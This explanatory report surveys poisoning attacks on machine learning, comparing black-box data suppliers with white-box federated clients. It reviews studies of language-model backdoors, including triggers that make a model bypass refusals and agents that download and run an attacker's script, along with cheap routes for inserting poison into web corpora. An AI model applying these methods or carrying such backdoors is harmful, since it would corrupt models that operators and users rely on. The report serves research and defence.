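# Black-box and white-box poisoning attackers in centralized and federated learning

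## What a poisoning attacker can see and what it can change

A poisoning attack tampers with a machine-learning model's training so that the resulting model behaves as the attacker wants. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers (often millions of them) that turn an input into an output, until the outputs fit a set of examples. An attacker can corrupt the model by tampering with either the examples or the adjustments. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, places the first such attacks in cybersecurity, with one in 2006 against software that generated signatures for computer worms and one in 2008 against spam filters. Poisoning differs from evasion, in which the attacker feeds crafted inputs to a trained model without changing it, and from privacy attacks, in which the attacker tries to extract information about the model or its training data.

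What a poisoning attacker can do depends on its role in training. In centralized learning, an operator gathers all the data in one place and trains the model there. The attacker usually supplies part of that data and sees little of the rest. In federated learning, many parties train a shared model without pooling their data, and each of them receives the model itself. The data supplier is usually called a black-box attacker and the federated participant a white-box attacker. These terms roughly describe what each can see, but they omit that the federated participant can also change the model in ways the data supplier cannot.

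### Goals and means

An untargeted attacker wants to lower the model's overall accuracy, even if only slightly. In *Back to the Drawing Board*, Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) describe a model that reads handwritten characters with about 85% accuracy normally and 78 to 82% under attack. They argue that an operator with no outside benchmark would assume the lower accuracy was the best achievable.

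A backdoor is planted behaviour that appears only on inputs with a chosen feature, or trigger, while the model works normally on everything else. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) describes an attacker who adds a small visual mark to training images of green cars so that the model learns to label marked green cars as birds. Anyone can then cause the error by adding the mark to a picture of a green car. The trigger can also be an ordinary feature, such as the racing stripes on cars used in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018), in which case nobody has to alter the picture. NIST's account of backdoors requires the attacker to control the test inputs as well as the training data, which fits the added mark but not the racing stripes. This report counts both as backdoors. Backdoor and untargeted attacks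 can also overlap, because, as Avent and colleagues point out, a backdoor whose trigger occurs in every test example is effectively an untargeted attack.

An attacker can pursue either goal through the data or the model. In data poisoning, the attacker only changes or adds training examples. The simplest version is label flipping, such as relabeling images of the digit 1 as 7. The attacker has less control in what NIST calls clean-label poisoning, where they choose the examples but someone else assigns the labels.

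In federated learning, model poisoning means sending a manipulated contribution directly to the server that assembles the shared model. NIST uses the term more broadly, to include a supplier hiding malicious code in a model before delivery.

In the federated setting, data poisoning is a special case of model poisoning. Poisoned examples change what a participant's software computes and sends, and a model poisoner could achieve the same effect by sending the same thing directly. Avent and colleagues conjecture that model poisoning is strictly stronger, though they knew of no formal proof. Shejwalkar and colleagues give a small example of why it should be. If a component outputs the larger of two numbers, its gradient with respect to either number (the slope used in training to adjust the model) is always 0 or 1. No set of examples can produce any other value, but a model poisoner can send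 any number. Data poisoning still has practical advantages. *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems* (2020) notes that it requires no tampering with the software on the device and that people with no expertise can do it.

### How the two kinds of training work

In centralized training, the operator collects examples from many sources, chooses an architecture (the arrangement of components whose parameters training sets) and runs a training algorithm, typically stochastic gradient descent. This algorithm takes small random batches of examples and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error on each batch. Data suppliers have usually finished contributing before the first batch. Avent and colleagues describe a malicious supplier as often limited to a static attack, in which it delivers the poison once, before training begins.

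Google researchers introduced federated learning in 2016, and Google's Gboard keyboard and Apple's Siri both use it. The parties that train on their own data are the clients, and the party that combines their results is the server. In the cross-device form the clients are phones or other devices, from thousands to billions of them, and the server samples only a few for each round. In the cross-silo form they are at most about a hundred organisations, such as banks or hospitals, and all of them take part in every round. A round runs as follows:

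1. The server selects clients and broadcasts the global model to them, that is, the shared model with its current parameters, together with a program for training it.
2. Each selected client runs the program on its own data and ends up with a slightly different local model.
3. The client subtracts the global model it received from its local model and sends the difference, called the update, to the server.
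4. The server combines the updates by some aggregation rule and uses the result to change the global model. Then the next round starts.

The simplest aggregation rule is averaging. Write $\theta_t$ for the global model at the start of round $t$, $\theta_t^{(i)}$ for the local model of client $i$ after training, and $m$ for the number of selected clients. The update of client $i$ and the new global model are

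$$\Delta_i = \theta_t^{(i)} - \theta_t, \qquad \theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \eta \cdot \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\Delta_i$$

where $\eta$ is the server's learning rate, which sets how far the server moves along the average update. If $\eta = 1$, the old global model cancels out and the new one is the plain average of the local models. Published formulas vary. Liang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Federated Learning Poisoning Attacks and Defenses*, weight each client by its share of the data, so a client with ten times as many examples counts ten times as much. Bagdasaryan and colleagues divide by the number $n$ of all participants instead of the $m$ selected ones, and in their notation the plain average corresponds to $\eta = n/m$.

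Averaging offers no protection against a client that sends absurd values, but some other rules do. A trimmed mean discards the largest and smallest values of each parameter before averaging, and norm-bounding scales down any update whose overall size exceeds a limit. Researchers call clients that may send arbitrary values Byzantine, a term from distributed computing, and call rules that tolerate them Byzantine-robust. Many of these rules have to examine individual updates, which conflicts with secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that shows the server only the sum of the updates. The protocol protects the clients' privacy but, as Bagdasaryan and colleagues observe, it also stops the server from spotting an anomalous update or tracing it to its sender.

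### From no-box to white-box

*Comprehensive Privacy Analysis of Deep Learning* (Nasr, Shokri and Houmansadr, 2018) clearly sets out how attackers differ in what they observe, though its subject is privacy. It studies membership inference, where the attacker tries to tell whether a particular record was in the training data. The black-box attacker can get the model's output for any input. The white-box attacker also has the architecture and parameters, and can therefore compute every intermediate value. Against a publicly available image classifier with 82% test accuracy, the black-box attack was right 54.5% of the time and the white-box attack 74.3%, where guessing would be right 50% of the time. This gain does not automatically carry over to poisoning, because more information directly helps an attacker who is trying to extract information, while a poisoner has to change something.

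Other authors define these terms differently. NIST's white-box attacker knows everything, including the training data, so a federated client, who knows the model but not other people's data, counts as "gray-box". *An Overview of Federated Deep Learning Privacy Attacks and Defensive Strategies* (2020) doesn't require a white-box attacker to know the private data, so the same client counts as white-box. In *Survey on Federated Learning Threats* (2022), Rodríguez-Barroso, Jiménez López and colleagues define a black-box attacker as one with no access to the target model at all. They think the centralized labels fit federated learning badly and prefer the term "client-side knowledge", which covers the shared model, the client's own local model and the client's own data.

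Taxonomies disagree most sharply about data poisoning. *On the Security & Privacy in Federated Learning* (Abad, Picek and colleagues, 2022) classes it as white-box because the attacker modifies the dataset. Shejwalkar and colleagues class it as no-box, meaning that the attacker cannot see the global model. A phone owner who mislabels photographs is therefore a white-box attacker in the first taxonomy and a no-box attacker in the second.

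It is less confusing to let the words describe only what the attacker can see of the model while training goes on. They then form a scale:

- A no-box attacker sees neither the parameters nor the outputs of the model in training. The term comes from Shejwalkar and colleagues, who include ignorance of the architecture in their definition but go on to test data poisoners both with and without that knowledge. Architecture is better treated as a separate item.
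- A black-box attacker cannot inspect the parameters but may see outputs for inputs of its choice. This follows Avent and colleagues.
- A stale white-box attacker can inspect only an earlier version of the parameters. Avent and colleagues added this case because federated learning produces it naturally: a phone that took part in round 40 still holds the parameters of round 40 when the server has moved on to round 60.
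- A white-box attacker can inspect the architecture and the current parameters. Avent and colleagues expect this in cross-silo systems, and in cross-device systems when the attacker controls so many devices that the server is likely to keep choosing some of them.

An attacker's access can change during training. The phone in round 40 had white-box access during that round, but its copy of the model went out of date when the server applied the updates. A data supplier who sees nothing during training may be able to query the finished product, but the outputs can only inform an attack on the next training run.

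### Observation and write access

Observation, what the attacker can see, needs to be kept apart from write access, what it can change. NIST does this by listing attacker capabilities separately from attacker knowledge, although one of its six capabilities, sending queries to a model and reading the answers, is really a form of observation. Avent and colleagues also have separate entries for the two in their table of an adversary's capabilities, which has five:

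- the attack vector: data, updates, or inputs after deployment
- model inspection, from black-box to white-box
- collusion: none, between clients in different rounds, or between clients in the same round
- the participation rate, from a single round to all of them
- adaptability: whether the attacker must fix its plan at the start or can revise it as training proceeds

Only the second is solely about observation. Adaptability depends on both observation and action, since an attacker that revises its plan needs something to react to and another chance to act.

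Nasr and colleagues varied a federated participant's write access while keeping its position fixed. A participant that only observed the shared model identified members of the training data with 72.2% accuracy. When it also sent updates crafted to make the model reveal more, accuracy rose to 76.7%.

The two attackers usually compared differ in several ways at once. A centralized data supplier sees nothing of the model in training and can change only examples, while a federated client sees the parameters and can send whole updates. If the client does more damage, we can't tell from that alone whether the cause is what it sees or what it can change. The supplier also typically acts once, whereas a client may act in every round it joins. The attacker's share of the training differs as well. Bagdasaryan and colleagues remark that traditional poisoning research gives the attacker a significant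 fraction of the data, while their federated attacker controls the entire training process, but for only one or a few participants.

Shejwalkar and colleagues show how closely these differences are linked. They combine data or model poisoning, no-box or white-box observation, and one-off or repeated attack into eight possible attackers, and argue that only two are of practical interest: the no-box data poisoner who acts once before training, and the white-box model poisoner who acts throughout. They exclude no-box model poisoning because, in their scheme, anyone who can write an update has already received the model. They exclude the white-box data poisoner because an attacker with that much access would choose model poisoning, the stronger attack. This is a reasonable prediction about attackers, but the exclusion is awkward for experiments, because an attacker that reads the parameters and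 changes only its data is the one that would show how much observation helps by itself.

The table compares the two typical positions. It assumes that the centralized supplier has no inside help and that the federated client receives the model through the ordinary protocol.

| | Centralized data supplier | Federated client |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Sees and changes its own examples | Sees and changes its own examples |
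| Training algorithm | Usually sees nothing of it | Sees and can alter the local part: program, learning rate, number of passes over the data |
| Architecture | Unknown, unless the operator publishes it | Known, since the client has to run the model |
| Parameters over time | Sees none during training | Sees the global model in each round it joins; can send any update in return |
| Other parties' contributions | Sees none | Sees no individual updates from honest clients, only their combined effect on later global models |
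| Aggregation rule | Does not arise | Runs on the server; the client may or may not know which rule it is |
| Feedback | None before the model's release | The next global model it receives |

The first row is the same for both attackers, because a federated client sees no more of other people's data than a centralized supplier does. *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems* concludes that the client therefore cannot use attacks that optimise the poison by studying the whole training distribution.

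Papers differ most on the row about the aggregation rule. Shejwalkar and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the rule. *XFED* (2026), which presents an untargeted model poisoning attack, assumes that the attacker does not know it and has only its own data, its own training code and the successive global models. Assumptions about other clients vary less. In *FLAegis* (2025), a paper on defences, malicious clients may show their updates to one another but never see those of honest clients, so an attacker that needs the honest clients' updates has to estimate them.

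### Ten clients and one parameter

In a hypothetical example, ten clients train a model whose only parameter is a predicted rating from 0 to 10. All ten take part in every round, and the server uses plain averaging with a learning rate of 1. Local training sets each client's copy of the parameter to the mean of that client's ratings.

At the start of a round the global model stands at 4. Each of the nine honest clients holds ratings with a mean of 5, so each sends an update of +1. If the tenth client sends an update $\Delta$, the new global model is

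$$4 + \frac{9 + \Delta}{10} = 4.9 + \frac{\Delta}{10}$$

An honest tenth client with the same kind of data would send +1, and the model would reach 5.

Suppose instead that the tenth client poisons its data but doesn't change the software. If it fills its dataset with 0s, its local model becomes 0, its update is −4, and the global model ends the round at 4.5. If it uses 10s, its local model becomes 10, its update is +6, and the global model ends at 5.5. No valid ratings can move the global model further in either direction. A client that writes its own update has no such limit. It can send −400, which moves the global model to −35.1, outside the rating scale.

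The tenth client can carry out either attack without knowing that the global model stood at 4. The data poisoner fills its dataset with 10s whatever the current value is, and sending −400 does damage from almost any starting point. Knowing the parameter is useful when the attacker wants a particular result. To move the global model to 7, the client must send exactly +21. It can calculate that number only if it knows both the current value of 4, which the server has just sent it, and the honest clients' total of 9, which it has not seen.

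## Centralized training: poisoning a model the attacker cannot see

In centralized training, an outside data supplier has neither of the numbers that the tenth client needed to move the model to a chosen value. The supplier provides some examples, and someone else later trains a model on them.

### The attacker's problem as a formula

Researchers usually write data poisoning as two nested optimisation problems. The operator looks for parameters that fit the training data. The attacker looks for poison examples that will lead the operator to parameters the attacker likes:

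$$\min_{D_p \in \mathcal{P}} A\big(\hat\theta(D_p)\big), \qquad \text{where} \quad \hat\theta(D_p) = \arg\min_{\theta} \sum_{(x,y)\,\in\, D_c \cup D_p} \ell(x, y; \theta)$$

The expression on the right is ordinary training, and the one on the left is the attack. *Wild Patterns* (2017), a review of attacks on machine learning, describes the attacker as maximising an objective instead of minimising a loss, which is equivalent. In both versions, the poison affects the attacker's score through the trained parameters, which an outside data supplier cannot see.

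| Symbol | Meaning | What an outside supplier knows |
|---|---|---|
| $D_p$ | The poison examples | Everything, since it chooses them |
| $\mathcal{P}$ | The sets of poison it is able to submit: how many examples, with or without control of the labels | Its own limits, but not what the operator will filter out |
| $D_c$ | The clean data | Hidden, apart from any public sources the operator names |
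| $\ell$ | The training loss, which measures the error on one example | Usually easy to guess |
| $\theta$ | The parameters, whose number and arrangement depend on the architecture | Hidden, unless the operator publishes the architecture |
| $\arg\min$ | The training algorithm, with its starting values, batch order and learning rate | Hidden |
| $\hat\theta(D_p)$ | The parameters after training | Hidden during training, and often afterwards |
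| $A$ | The attacker's loss, for example the error on outputs it wants to cause | The attacker chooses it, but cannot compute it without $\hat\theta$ |

The $\arg\min$ is an idealisation. Real training stops short of the minimum, at a point that depends on random choices. *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (2022), a paper on defences, assumes a worst-case attacker who knows the architecture, the learning rate and the defence. That attacker still cannot influence the starting values or the sampling of batches.

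To solve the problem directly, the attacker must calculate how a small change to a poison example would change the trained parameters, and in turn $A$. According to the survey *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020), early attacks on simple models did this only where they could solve the training problem exactly. Later attacks approximated training with several steps of gradient descent and traced the poison's effect back through those steps. The survey treats other poisoning methods as heuristics for the same two-level problem. An outsider needs a model to train for this calculation, so it has to use a surrogate in place of the hidden one.

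The calculation matters when the attacker wants an exact prediction. Suppose an operator trains the rating model from the ten-client example centrally, by averaging 100 ratings. Of these, 90 are honest, with a mean of 5, and 10 come from the attacker. To bring the prediction to exactly 5.2, the attacker must submit ratings of 7, because (450 + 70)/100 = 5.2. It can work this out only if it knows the number and mean of the honest ratings. If their mean were 4, the same ratings of 7 would produce a prediction of 4.3. But an attacker who only wants to raise the prediction can submit ten 10s without knowing anything about the honest ratings.

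### Attacks that need none of the hidden terms

Label flipping is the classification version of submitting 10s, and in its plain form it too requires no knowledge of the parameters, the architecture or the other data. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a refinement that solves the two-level problem to decide which labels to change. The plain attack is weak because the honest data may contain hundreds of similar, correctly labelled images for every mislabelled one. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) remarks that modern networks are extremely resilient to random label noise.

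A small share of poison should in fact do very little general damage. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, work out the case where the loss is smooth. If poison makes up a share $\varepsilon$ of the data, the optimal parameters move from $\theta_0$ to

$$\theta_\varepsilon \approx \theta_0 - \varepsilon H^{-1} g$$

where $g$ is the difference between the slopes of the poison loss and the clean loss at $\theta_0$, and $H$ is the curvature of the clean loss there. The parameters move in proportion to $\varepsilon$. But $\theta_0$ is the bottom of the clean loss, where the surface is flat, so the error on clean data grows only with $\varepsilon^2$, and half the poison does a quarter of the damage. When Halder and colleagues trained real language models on randomly poisoned text, the damage followed $C\varepsilon^a$ with an exponent $a$ that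 was not a whole number and that changed with model size and training time. In either case the damage depends on the attacker's share of the data. If the corpus grows tenfold, an untargeted attacker needs about ten times as much poison to keep the same share.

A backdoor avoids this competition with the honest data. The attacker submits examples that pair a trigger with a chosen output, and the training sum splits into two parts:

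$$\sum_{D_c} \ell(x,y;\theta) \;+\; \sum_{D_p} \ell(x,y;\theta)$$

If the trigger never occurs in the clean data, a model that detects it and responds with the chosen output lowers the second sum without raising the first. This argument applies to any architecture, as long as training reduces the loss, the model has spare capacity, and the trigger reaches the model in a form it can detect. Zhao and colleagues note that deep networks can memorise poisoned samples without getting much worse on benign ones. The attack would fail if, for example, the operator shrank every image until a small trigger disappeared.

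The model also has to connect the output with the trigger rather than something else in the poisoned examples, and here clean data helps the attacker. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) trained a small classifier on handwritten digits. The poison was 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 with a white patch in the corner and the label 7, and the rest of the training set was correctly labelled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9. When they put the patch on test images of 5, 6, 8 and 9, the model classified 9.8% of them as 7. Adding 9,000 correctly labelled, unpatched images of 0 to 4 to the training set raised this to 60.5%.

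They explain this with a regression. Suppose the task (here, recognising a digit from 0 to 4) contributes $a$ to the strength of the unwanted behaviour, and the trigger contributes $b$. Every poisoned example contains both, so the poisoned data show only that $a + b = 1$. Regularisation, a penalty on large parameters, then favours attributing the behaviour to the task. Clean examples contain the task without the trigger and don't show the behaviour, so they force $a$ to 0 and $b$ to 1.

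A blind attacker therefore depends on clean data it cannot see, although a large corpus probably contains plenty of it. The attacker also cannot judge its poison by training a model on the poison alone. Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an open language model, on 600 examples in which a user called Michael asked for the name of a bird and got an obsolete 19th-century one. The model adopted a 19th-century persona in 8.1% of its answers to Michael on other subjects. When they added 20,000 clean examples to the training data, the rate rose to 71.9%.

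### How many documents a backdoor takes

Large language models first learn to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge corpus, mostly from the public web. Earlier work on poisoning this stage, called pretraining, assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the corpus, such as 0.1%. In a corpus of 260 billion tokens, that would be 260 million tokens.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether the number of poisoned documents matters more than their percentage of the training data. They trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, each on about 20 tokens per parameter, a standard ratio for efficient training. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount, so the datasets ran from 6 billion to 260 billion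 tokens. For each combination of model and dataset size, they inserted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions and repeated each run with three random seeds, training 72 models in all.

Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger string and then 400 to 900 random tokens. The backdoor was meant to make the model write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. Making these documents required a public text collection and a public list of tokens, but nothing from the target model. Souly and colleagues measured success by comparing the perplexity (a measure of unpredictability) of the model's output with and without the trigger. They counted an increase of more than 50 as a successful attack.

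The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, and the increase in perplexity exceeded 200 by the end of training. Those 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The largest model was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this didn't protect it. One likely reason is that larger models learn more from each example. The clean text also contained nothing that contradicted the trigger.

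The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their percentage in fine-tuning, where an operator trains an existing model further on a smaller dataset. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned the open model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests except when a trigger followed them. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed how many poisoned ones the attack needed. They got similar results with GPT-3.5-turbo, which they could fine-tune only through OpenAI's public interface, without seeing the parameters or knowing the training method. In a test where the trigger made the model answer in German, between 50 and 90 poisoned examples gave a success rate above 80% at all three dataset sizes tested.

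The pretraining attack was no-box, but the fine-tuning attacks were black-box because they used the model's outputs from before fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues had GPT-3.5-turbo write the German answers itself so that they would resemble its normal output, and in the other experiment they kept only harmful questions that the original model refused.

Souly and colleagues say that they did not show a complete attack on a finished product. Operators follow pretraining with post-training, which turns a text predictor into an assistant, and the gibberish experiments stopped before that stage. To simulate post-training for the German backdoor, they trained poisoned models to answer German questions in English. Between 50 and 100 such examples greatly weakened the backdoor in GPT-3.5-turbo, and longer training brought it close to zero in Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters. They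 also left open whether more complex behaviour needs more poison. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) similarly argues that producing gibberish in models much smaller than the frontier ones does not prove that 250 documents could teach a frontier model to steal data.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied both questions in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, then post-trained each one on clean data as an agent that runs commands on a computer. The backdoor made the agent download and run a script from the attacker's server. The attacker did not know the architecture, the tokenizer (which splits text into tokens), the mix of clean data or the chat template (which marks who is speaking in a conversation).

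This last unknown mattered a great deal. Hu and colleagues wrote one version of the poison as sample conversations in 32 public chat formats, deliberately leaving out the one the model would use. The other version stated the rule in ordinary prose, such as a note about a software change. The trigger was a file path containing the word "anthropic", and poison made up 0.1% of the corpus. After post-training, the 4-billion-parameter agent ran the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of prompts if it had been trained on the prose, and on 3.2% if it had been trained on the conversations. Stating the rule worked better because it did not depend on a format the attacker had to guess.

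A backdoor planted in pretraining can therefore survive post-training, but this one took roughly 500,000 short documents, at a poisoning rate of 0.1%, which is far more than 250. Hu and colleagues also tried smaller amounts with a different trigger, a rare string of characters, which was much weaker to begin with. With 2,500 poisoned documents, the 4-billion-parameter agent ran the command on 1.4% of prompts, a result from a single training run. The evidence that a near-constant number of documents is enough is therefore good for simple changes in output, but much weaker for harmful actions that have to survive post-training.

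It is also unclear whether larger models are more vulnerable. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, the success rate with the file path rose from 13.1% to 51.9% to 92.7% as the models grew. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite for poison that made models favour one brand over another, such as Boeing over Airbus. After post-training, the 65-million-parameter model kept about 40% of the bias, and the 709-million-parameter model kept less than 15%. The two sets of experiments differ in the behaviour the poison taught, the model sizes and the post-training data, so they can't settle the question.

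### Getting examples into the corpus

In all of these experiments, the researchers put the poison in the training data themselves. Carlini and colleagues studied how an outsider with few resources and no inside knowledge could get it there.

Their first method, split-view poisoning, exploits the way large image datasets are published. LAION-400M, for example, is a list of about 400 million web addresses with captions, and users must download the images from those addresses. Some of the domains have expired since the list came out. An attacker can buy one and serve different images to everyone who downloads the dataset afterwards. Carlini and colleagues calculated that $60 a year would buy control of 0.01% of the images, or about 40,000.

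The attacker cannot change the captions, but it can read them and buy domains that host images with captions that suit its purpose. Carlini and colleagues simulated this by replacing 1,000 images in their own copy of LAION-400M, 0.00025% of the total, and training a model on the result. The model misclassified a chosen picture as the category they wanted in 60% of cases. Attacks meant to make a safety filter flag a harmless picture as obscene worked more than 90% of the time.

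Their second method, frontrunning, targets Wikipedia. Editors often remove vandalism within minutes, but training datasets use snapshots that Wikipedia takes twice a month. The snapshot program processes articles in a fixed order, so an attacker can predict when it will reach a given article, usually to within about half an hour. An edit made just before then stays in the snapshot even if an editor soon reverts it. From past edits, Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could poison 6.5% of English Wikipedia articles this way, although edit limits and account blocks would reduce that in practice. They made no edits themselves. They also looked for signs that anyone had used the domain attack and found none.

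Both methods have partial remedies. A dataset's maintainer can publish a cryptographic hash of each image, a short code that changes if the image changes at all. Six of the datasets adopted this after Carlini and colleagues warned their maintainers. But harmless resizing also changes the hash. Of the 2.9 million images from one 2018 dataset that were still online in 2023, only 1.1 million matched the originals. Wikipedia could take snapshots of its articles in random order, or hold each snapshot for a day so that editors' corrections could be added before its release.

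An attacker can also post comments on other people's websites. Graf and colleagues estimated how many would end up in a training corpus by multiplying three probabilities:

$$0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055 \approx 0.0013$$

They found comment sections on 3.4% of the pages in a large public web crawl. When they replaced existing comments with poison in stored copies of such pages, 71.9% of the poison survived conversion to plain text. Filters for language and quality then let through 5.5% of what remained. Overall, about 0.13% of pages would carry the poison into the corpus, so an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to place 250 poisoned documents. Most of those attempts would fail because the page has no comment section, which an attacker can see. An attacker who tried only pages with comment sections would need about 6,300 comments by the same figures, provided that the crawler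 visits those pages.

Graf and colleagues take the target of 250 documents from Souly and colleagues, whose documents averaged 1,680 tokens and contained little apart from the poison. The comments averaged only 37.5 words, and nobody has shown that 250 ordinary web pages with one such poisoned comment each would have the same effect.

### What the attacker gives up by not seeing the model

A blind attacker has to choose its poison before it knows what model it is attacking. Souly and colleagues point out that the defender moves second and can inspect both the dataset and the trained model. The attacker can still plan to change part of the attack later. Hu and colleagues' backdoor downloads a script from a fixed address, so the attacker can rewrite the script after the model is in use, but cannot change the trigger or the address.

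The attacker also doesn't know what the operator will remove. It can test its text on publicly released filters, as Graf and colleagues assume, but a company's private filters may differ. Some operators also have a language model rewrite web text before training. When Graf and colleagues tested this, the rewriting removed the signal from gibberish poison of the kind used in the 250-document study, but about two thirds of the false claims in more natural text survived. They also considered placing poison in paid advertisements, but found that the crawler's plain text didn't include the ads. An attacker who had bought ads would have wasted the money and might not have found out.

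The attacker must also guess how much poison to use. In Souly and colleagues' experiments with GPT-3.5-turbo, the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success rose from 20 to 90 when they reduced a learning-rate setting from 16 to 1. An outsider doesn't know the learning rate or how much training on clean data will follow and weaken the backdoor. The attacker can submit far more poison than it expects to need, but a larger batch is easier to notice.

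The attacker gets little feedback, and gets it late. The owner of an expired domain can see in its server logs that someone has downloaded the images, but not whether they trained a model on them. After the model is released, an attacker with access to it can try the trigger, but a weak backdoor may not show up. At the rate Hu and colleagues measured with 2,500 documents, an attacker would need roughly 2,300 attempts on average to see it work once. If nothing happens, the attacker can't tell whether the crawler missed the page, a filter removed the text, there was too little poison, or post-training erased the backdoor. Its next chance is the operator's next training run, which may be months later and use different data and filters. A federated client can start correcting its attack in the next round it joins.

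## Centralized training: substitutes for the hidden model

An attacker can plan a plain backdoor without a model, but needs a trigger, and often labels or outputs that an inspector could recognise as wrong. Some attackers can use neither. In *Witches' Brew*, Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020) imagine an attacker who wants a security system to classify a particular bag as safe. People check the training images, so the attacker can submit only normal-looking pictures with correct labels, and cannot alter the picture of the bag when the system scans it. The attacker must therefore make small changes to the submitted pictures, calculated to have a precise effect on the trained parameters. Because the attacker cannot see those parameters, it calculates the changes on a surrogate model and hopes that the poison will transfer, that is, have the same effect on the operator's model. Geiping and colleagues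 describe the result as a backdoor that only one image triggers.

### Optimising poison on a surrogate

The attack in *Witches' Brew* works as follows:

1. The attacker chooses the target picture $x_t$ and the false label $y_{\text{adv}}$ it wants the model to give.
2. It trains or downloads a surrogate with parameters $\theta_s$.
3. It calculates how the surrogate's parameters would have to move for the surrogate to give the target the false label.
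4. It takes ordinary pictures whose correct label is $y_{\text{adv}}$ and adjusts their pixels until training on them would move the parameters in nearly the same direction. Each pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 255, may change only slightly, typically by at most 8 or 16.
5. It gets the pictures into the training set, and the operator trains a new model.

In step 4, the attacker maximises the cosine of the angle between two gradients:

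$$\cos\Big(\nabla_\theta\, \ell(x_t, y_{\text{adv}};\theta_s),\;\; \sum_i \nabla_\theta\, \ell(x_i+\delta_i, y_i;\theta_s)\Big)$$

where $\delta_i$ is the change to picture $i$. To see why this helps, write $A(\theta)$ for the attacker's loss $\ell(x_t, y_{\text{adv}};\theta)$. If the operator takes a training step of size $\alpha$ against a gradient $g$, the attacker's loss becomes

$$A(\theta - \alpha g) \approx A(\theta) - \alpha\, \nabla A(\theta)\cdot g$$

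When the angle between $\nabla A$ and $g$ is less than 90 degrees, their inner product is positive, and the operator's training lowers the attacker's loss.

However, the attacker has aligned the gradients only at $\theta_s$, and the operator's model starts from different random values and passes through many others during training. Geiping and colleagues prove that the attacker's loss keeps falling if the alignment persists and the steps are small enough, but whether it persists has to be tested by experiment. When they trained ResNet-18, a common image network, the average alignment stayed positive throughout training on poisoned data but was consistently negative after the first phase of training on clean data.

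Huang, Geiping and colleagues (2020), in *MetaPoison*, had earlier used a more expensive method that simulates a short stretch of training. The surrogate takes two training steps on a mixture of clean and poisoned pictures, and the attacker then traces its loss back to the pixels:

$$\theta_1 = \theta_0 - \alpha \nabla_\theta L(\theta_0, \delta), \qquad \theta_2 = \theta_1 - \alpha \nabla_\theta L(\theta_1, \delta), \qquad \delta \leftarrow \delta - \beta\, \nabla_\delta A(\theta_2)$$

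Here $L$ is the training loss, and $\beta$ sets how far the pixels move. Poison made with a single surrogate overfitted to that network at that stage of training and failed to steer freshly initialised ones. Huang and colleagues therefore averaged over 24 surrogates at different stages of training and reset each one to new random values when it finished training. Geiping and colleagues estimated that this method would take more than 500 days on one graphics processor to poison ImageNet, a collection of over a million pictures. Their own method took less than four hours and could use a public pretrained model as the surrogate.

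### How well the poison transferred

Huang and colleagues tested their attack on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training images in ten classes. They chose ten target pictures for each pair of classes and trained six new models from scratch on each poisoned dataset, using different random starting values and batch orders. When they altered 500 training images (1%) for each target, the attack succeeded in 40 to 90% of cases, depending on the architecture and the classes. It succeeded less often when they altered fewer images. Not knowing the starting values or batch order made the attack take more computation to prepare but did not prevent it.

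An unknown architecture was a bigger obstacle. Poison that Huang and colleagues made on ResNet20 worked more than 70% of the time on two other networks, but poison made on VGG13, an older design, did much worse on ResNet20 than ResNet20 poison did on VGG13. Geiping and colleagues made poison on ResNet-18 with a pixel limit of 8 and got 45% success on the same architecture, 36% on MobileNet-V2 and 8% on VGG11. When they used six surrogates, two of each architecture, success rose to 49% on ResNet-18, 38% on MobileNet-V2 and 35% on VGG11. Keeping the architecture secret therefore gives an operator little protection if it comes from a short list of popular ones.

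Data augmentation can also make poisoning fail. Many operators randomly shift, crop or flip each training image, which can spoil the attacker's pixel changes. Geiping and colleagues' attack worked every time on CIFAR-10 models trained without augmentation, but only 32.5% of the time on models trained with it. When they applied random shifts, crops and flips while making the poison, the success rate rose to 91.25%. The attacker needs to know which kinds of augmentation the operator uses, but not the random choices for each image.

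*Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2019) identifies the target model's inherent vulnerability and the surrogate's complexity as the two main influences on transfer. Zhao and colleagues report that the optimised version of label flipping, which alters labels rather than pictures, also transfers to black-box models.

Both teams also tried their poison on Google's Cloud AutoML, a commercial service that trained a model on a customer's data without revealing the architecture or the training method. Huang and colleagues uploaded CIFAR-10 with poison made on ResNet20 and trained 20 models, two for each of ten target birds. With 0.5% of the data poisoned, more than 15% of the attacks succeeded. Geiping and colleagues uploaded a poisoned ImageNet for a single target, allowing pixel changes of up to 32. The false label was among the model's top five guesses in all five runs and came first in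 one. The poison evidently had some effect on a truly hidden model, but five runs on one target are too few to give a reliable success rate.

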